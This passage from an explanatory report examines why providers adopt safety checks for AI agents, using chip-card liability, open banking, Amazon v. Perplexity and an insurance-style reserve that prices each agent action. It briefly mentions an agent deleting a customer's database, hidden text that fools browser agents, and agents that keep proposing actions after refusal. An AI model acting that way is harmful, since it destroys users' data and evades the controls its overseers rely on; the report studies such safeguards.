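Building a check costs a small provider almost as much as a large one. Suppose the service bears half the losses, and its losses, gains and friction all grow in proportion to its number of customers. It then gains $21 per customer before the $120,000 cost, so it needs about 5,700 customers to break even. A smaller service would do better to rent the check from a hosting platform or identity company. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company with $200,000 in the bank can't cover a $2 million loss, whatever its contract says.

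Railway's quick changes after the PocketOS deletion suggest that concern for reputation can partly replace liability as a reason for services to adopt checks. This works best when a customer complains in public and the fix takes little work.

### Chip cards in the United States

American shops faced this problem with chip cards. When a criminal used a copy of a card's magnetic stripe in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. A chip makes such copies much less useful because it produces a new code for each payment, but only if the shop's terminal can read the chip. Shops would have had to buy terminals that mainly saved the banks money.

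Visa announced in 2011 that it would change who pays for counterfeit card fraud, and the main card networks applied the new rule in shops on 1 October 2015. From then on, if someone used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the shop's acquirer bore the loss and would normally pass it on to the shop. If the bank hadn't issued a chip card, the bank still bore the loss.

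Visa counted about 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.1 million in December 2018. At the shops that had upgraded, it reported 76% less counterfeit fraud by value than before the shift. Some shops would have replaced old terminals anyway, so the liability rule doesn't explain all of the growth. Petrol stations offer a rough comparison, though. Replacing payment equipment in pumps is expensive, so the networks postponed the stations' deadline from 2017 to 2020 and then to April 2021, and many stations put off the work too.

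Total fraud didn't fall at first. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud dropped from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. The chip didn't protect card numbers typed into websites, and the new rule gave online shops no reason to do more.

The shift was easier with cards than it would be with agents, for two reasons. The networks could impose the rule because few shops can afford to turn down cards, whereas nobody has such power over every company with an API. The networks had also agreed on one chip standard, EMV, so a single terminal could read every brand of card.

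The networks haven't made a comparable rule for agents' mistakes. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Fortune asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase. Mastercard didn't name a responsible party and pointed to Verifiable Intent, its record of what the cardholder allowed. A good record helps settle a dispute, but until the parties know their share of the loss, they can't work out whether a check would save them more than it costs.

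### Open banking by order

Changing who bears the losses probably wouldn't have persuaded banks to open their systems to budgeting apps and rival payment services. *G* was likely negative for a bank, because some of those companies wanted to win its customers.

Without an official way to get customers' bank data, many apps asked people for their online banking passwords and logged in as them, a practice called *screen scraping*. The password gave the app access to everything the customer could see, often more than the app needed, and the bank had trouble telling the app from the customer. Websites today have the same trouble telling an agent from a person when the agent uses that person's logged-in browser.

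In 2017, the UK's competition authority ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to build interfaces to a common standard, and the system started in January 2018. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, began to apply the same month, and its detailed security rules followed in September 2019. Under both, the customer logs in with the bank and approves a particular kind of access for an app. The app must have a regulator's permission to operate and must identify itself to the bank. If the customer has approved only reading transactions, the app can't make payments.

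The UK system took two years to reach a million users, but more than 15 million people and businesses were using it by July 2025. Few banks would have built it voluntarily on the same terms, so this growth is probably due mostly to the order.

Customers originally had to log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected, and many connections lapsed. In 2022, the UK began letting people reconfirm with the app instead, and the EU later extended its interval to 180 days. PSD2 also let banks design their own interfaces, though they had little reason to build good ones for competitors. As a result, an app that worked across Europe had to support many versions of varying quality.

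Canada is now following the same route. Its draft regulations would require banks to share account and transaction data when a customer asks. They had no clear launch date when McLauchlan (2026) described them in June in *Feds release proposed open banking regulations*.

### JPMorgan's price for access

Section 1033 of a 2010 US law gives consumers a right to their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finished the detailed rule only in October 2024, and banking groups sued the same day. The rule required banks to share the data through secure interfaces and banned them from charging for it. In 2025, the CFPB decided to rewrite the rule, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped it from enforcing the old one in the meantime.

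In July 2025, without waiting for the outcome, JPMorgan Chase told *data aggregators*, the companies that connect apps to banks, that it would start charging them. By November, it had agreements with the aggregators behind more than 95% of the requests it received.

The CFPB has since moved toward the banks' position. In August 2026, it was going ahead with lifting the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026) explained that the Trump administration was still reviewing the proposal before its release. Experts told Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, that another lawsuit was likely from either banks or financial technology companies, depending on how the rule treats fees.

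A fee for access through a controlled interface raises *G*. A bank that earns money from each request has a reason to keep its interface secure and working. But if the price is too high, some apps will close and others may go back to asking for passwords, which would undo the security gain.

Charging per request would be especially expensive for agents, because they can check an account far more often than a person does. At a hypothetical price of one cent per request, an app that fetches a balance once a day would cost $3.65 a year, while an agent that fetches it every hour would cost $87.60.

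Supporters of bank control say it protects customers. In the opinion piece *Your bank data are being stolen*, Marchand (2026) argues that forcing banks to share data with aggregators increases the risk of identity theft. Many financial technology companies see the fees banks charge for access as a way to hold back competitors. Comparing the fees with the cost of running the interface would help to decide between these views. If a bank charges roughly what requests cost it, protection is a plausible explanation, but a price based on what a rival can afford has little to do with security.

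### Amazon v. Perplexity

JPMorgan charges outside software for access, whereas Amazon has tried to keep some of it out altogether. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a user, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order about a week later.

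The Ninth Circuit's decision turned on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out in detail:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as what to click.
4. The assistant carries them out in the browser.

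The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. On 4 August, the judges threw out the order because Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. They regarded the assistant as a tool that the user uses to gain access. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that wasn't enough to count as accessing Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

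As the lawyer McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But they limited their decision to this law and the facts before them. An agent whose browser runs on the developer's servers would be a different case, because those servers would contact Amazon directly.

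The court did not give agents a right to enter, either. It said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Claims based on contract, tort and intellectual property also remain open, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case has gone back to the district court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

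A provider can refuse a request without a court order, however. The evening before it filed the new complaint, Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the terms they had agreed to. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

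#### Protecting customers or shutting out rivals

Amazon says it blocked Muse over security, privacy and transparency concerns (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage and can't see them. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity also cites Comet's "well-documented security vulnerabilities". These worries are reasonable given how often hidden text still fools browser agents.

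Perplexity calls Amazon's lawsuit an "exclusionary tactic" to protect Amazon's own AI plans, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising. The judges shared part of this concern and wrote that the order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

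The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others filed a brief supporting Perplexity's side of the appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Someone can hold that view of the law without thinking that Amazon's motive is to exclude rivals.

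In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman says websites need the power to refuse access so they can fend off attacks, but will claim more of it than they need. If every site can set its own contractual barriers, he says, people may break rules they never knew about.

Amazon is probably motivated by both security and commercial interest. It complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which may make shopping worse for customers but also threatens Amazon's business. A better test of its motives would be how it treats an agent that identifies itself, never handles a password and holds a token with narrow limits. If Amazon allowed such an agent, security would explain most of the dispute. But Amazon's spokesperson said that agents should respect a provider's decision "about whether or not to participate", which would let Amazon refuse even a safe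 agent.

A general right to refuse agents would weaken the identity systems that providers need for their checks. A developer who expects a ban has a reason to disguise the agent as an ordinary browser. Hardt's AAuth hides an agent's identity in some modes because of the fear of such bans.

### The customers that agents bring

Few shops can turn agents away as easily as Amazon can. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop earns $4 on an order placed through an agent and $5 on one that a person places directly, because people look at advertisements and agents don't. If the shop blocks 1,000 agent orders, it loses $4,000 and earns $5 for each customer who comes back to order directly. Blocking therefore increases its earnings only if more than 80% of those customers return.

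A store with loyal customers, stored addresses and fast delivery may reach 80%. A small shop selling the same shoes as fifty others almost certainly won't, so it will have to admit agents and may skip checks that drive them to a competitor. The small shop's *F* in the inequality is high. If a confirmation step makes an agent abandon the order, the agent can try another shop within seconds.

For now, purchases that agents make without a person's approval are a small part of the business they bring. In a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. Most of the business from agents will probably come from people who still approve the final order, and asking for confirmation does the shop little harm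 when the buyer expects it anyway.

### The race to set payment standards

Visa and Mastercard have a stronger reason than most providers to add checks, because the checks could bring them business for many years. On 17 September 2026, Mastercard launched an option that lets people give an agent a virtual card. Cardholders can cap spending on the card, limit it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. Visa is still rolling out its own programme.

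Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide told Sataua, "This is a land grab for infrastructure standards." He expects that whoever sets the standards could keep the payments on its own network for decades. ACI sells payment software, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the incentive is clear because switching is expensive once shops have built their checkout around one network's tokens and list of approved agents.

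The race makes *G* large for the networks, which explains why they are building controls before many consumers want them. But it may raise *C* for shops. One terminal worked for every brand of chip card, whereas a shop that has to support Visa's signatures, Mastercard's tokens and Google's mandates separately could pay for similar checks three times. A small shop may wait to see which system wins.

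A network that decides which agents count as approved could also favour its partners, as Amazon could favour its own assistant. Common rules would reduce both problems, and the FIDO Alliance's role in AP2 and the card networks' work with Ant International are steps toward them. But each company has its own products to sell, so the companies are more likely to cooperate on the basic format than to agree on a single system.

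### Pricing each action like insurance

The inequality relies on an average yearly loss, which hides the difference between a harmless lookup and the deletion of a database. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes to price each action separately, before the agent takes it:

1. The agent starts with a *reserve*, a fixed budget for possible losses.
2. When the model proposes an action, ordinary software sorts it into one of seven classes. It uses the tool's technical description, so the model can't talk its way into a cheaper class.
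3. The software compares the action with a safe alternative and sets a *toll*, a cautious estimate of the extra loss the action could cause.
4. If the toll fits into the remaining reserve, the action goes ahead and the reserve shrinks. If it doesn't, the software takes the safe alternative, asks a person or records a failure.

The safe alternatives depend on the class.

| Kind of action | Safe alternative |
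|---|---|
| Reading, adding data, or a small payment | The action itself, with no toll |
| Reversible change to existing data | Show what would change without changing it |
| Irreversible deletion or change | Record the proposal in a log |
| Large payment | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Commitment to an outside party, such as a legal email | Pass it to a person |

Suppose an agent has a reserve of $100 and proposes three large refunds with a toll of $40 each. The first two go ahead and leave $20 in the reserve. The third is no more dangerous than the others, but it becomes a draft for a person to approve because the agent has used most of the risk that somebody agreed to cover.

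Chen applied the method to database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority to act varied 22-fold between these settings, from 289 to 6,457. A single budget for all agents would therefore be far too tight in some jobs or far too loose in others.

In a live test on a database, three models caused no losses when the reserve was low. This is limited evidence, because a low reserve also blocks a lot of legitimate work. The models also differed in how often they made further proposals after a refusal. This finding is more useful, because an insurer could charge more for an agent whose model keeps making them.

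Prices like these could reward providers for better checks. Deleting a volume at Railway used to be irreversible as far as the customer could tell. With a 48-hour undo period, the same request could arguably count as reversible and carry a lower toll. Customers with insured agents would then have a reason to prefer providers that offer undo periods, and this would add to *G* without any change in the law.

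Small payments are a weak point because they carry no toll, so an agent could make many of them unless something else adds them up. Chen says a companion paper proves that splitting an action doesn't help an agent within a single budget, but if the agent works under several budgets, its payments would have to be added up across all of them.

Insurers would also need good estimates of the losses, but they have little experience with agents. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so one new piece of hidden text could fool many of their agents on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. A reserve large enough to cover agents that fail separately could be far too small if many fail at once. Insurers would have to limit how much they cover for any one model, or charge for the chance of a shared failure.

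### Voluntary standards, liability and mandates

If adoption stays voluntary, the checks will probably spread first where the provider bears the loss or can sell the check, as with banks, card networks and companies that sell data platforms to large businesses. Cheap safeguards that inconvenience users little, such as undo periods and spending limits, should spread more widely. Detailed permissions will spread more slowly at small services, where customers don't ask about them until after an incident. Providers could also use a voluntary standard to admit their partners' agents and refuse their rivals'.

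A liability rule would affect more providers. If it were modelled on the rule for chip cards, it would charge the loss to whichever party failed to support the safer option. A provider that offered no token narrow enough for a customer's task would pay for the damage that the excess permission made possible, but the customer would pay if it chose a broader token when a narrow one was available. Railway would probably have had to cover much of PocketOS's loss, while Salesforce's customers would have had to cover their losses from not using its address restrictions.

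Such a rule needs records that show which options were available and who chose what, and signed approvals like those in AP2 would help. It would work better for a deleted database than for leaked data, since a leak is hard to price or trace to one token. It could also backfire, because a provider that becomes liable for agents' actions can avoid the cost by banning agents, and small providers that can't afford the checks might ban them. Insurance or a cap on liability would make a ban less tempting.

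A mandate can require access and security together, as open banking did. For example, a regulator could order large online shops to admit any agent that identifies itself and holds the user's narrow approval, and let them refuse the rest. Amazon would then have to accept a rival's safe agent, but could still block one that hides its identity or asks for passwords. The regulator would need to test the interfaces, decide who may charge for them and keep the technical rules up to date.

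That much work is practical for banks, which already have regulators and offer broadly similar accounts. It would be much harder for the thousands of small services that agents use, because each has its own kinds of data and actions. A mandate for them would have to be limited to basics such as read-only tokens, expiry dates and a delay before permanent deletion. The delay alone would have given PocketOS time to reverse the deletion.
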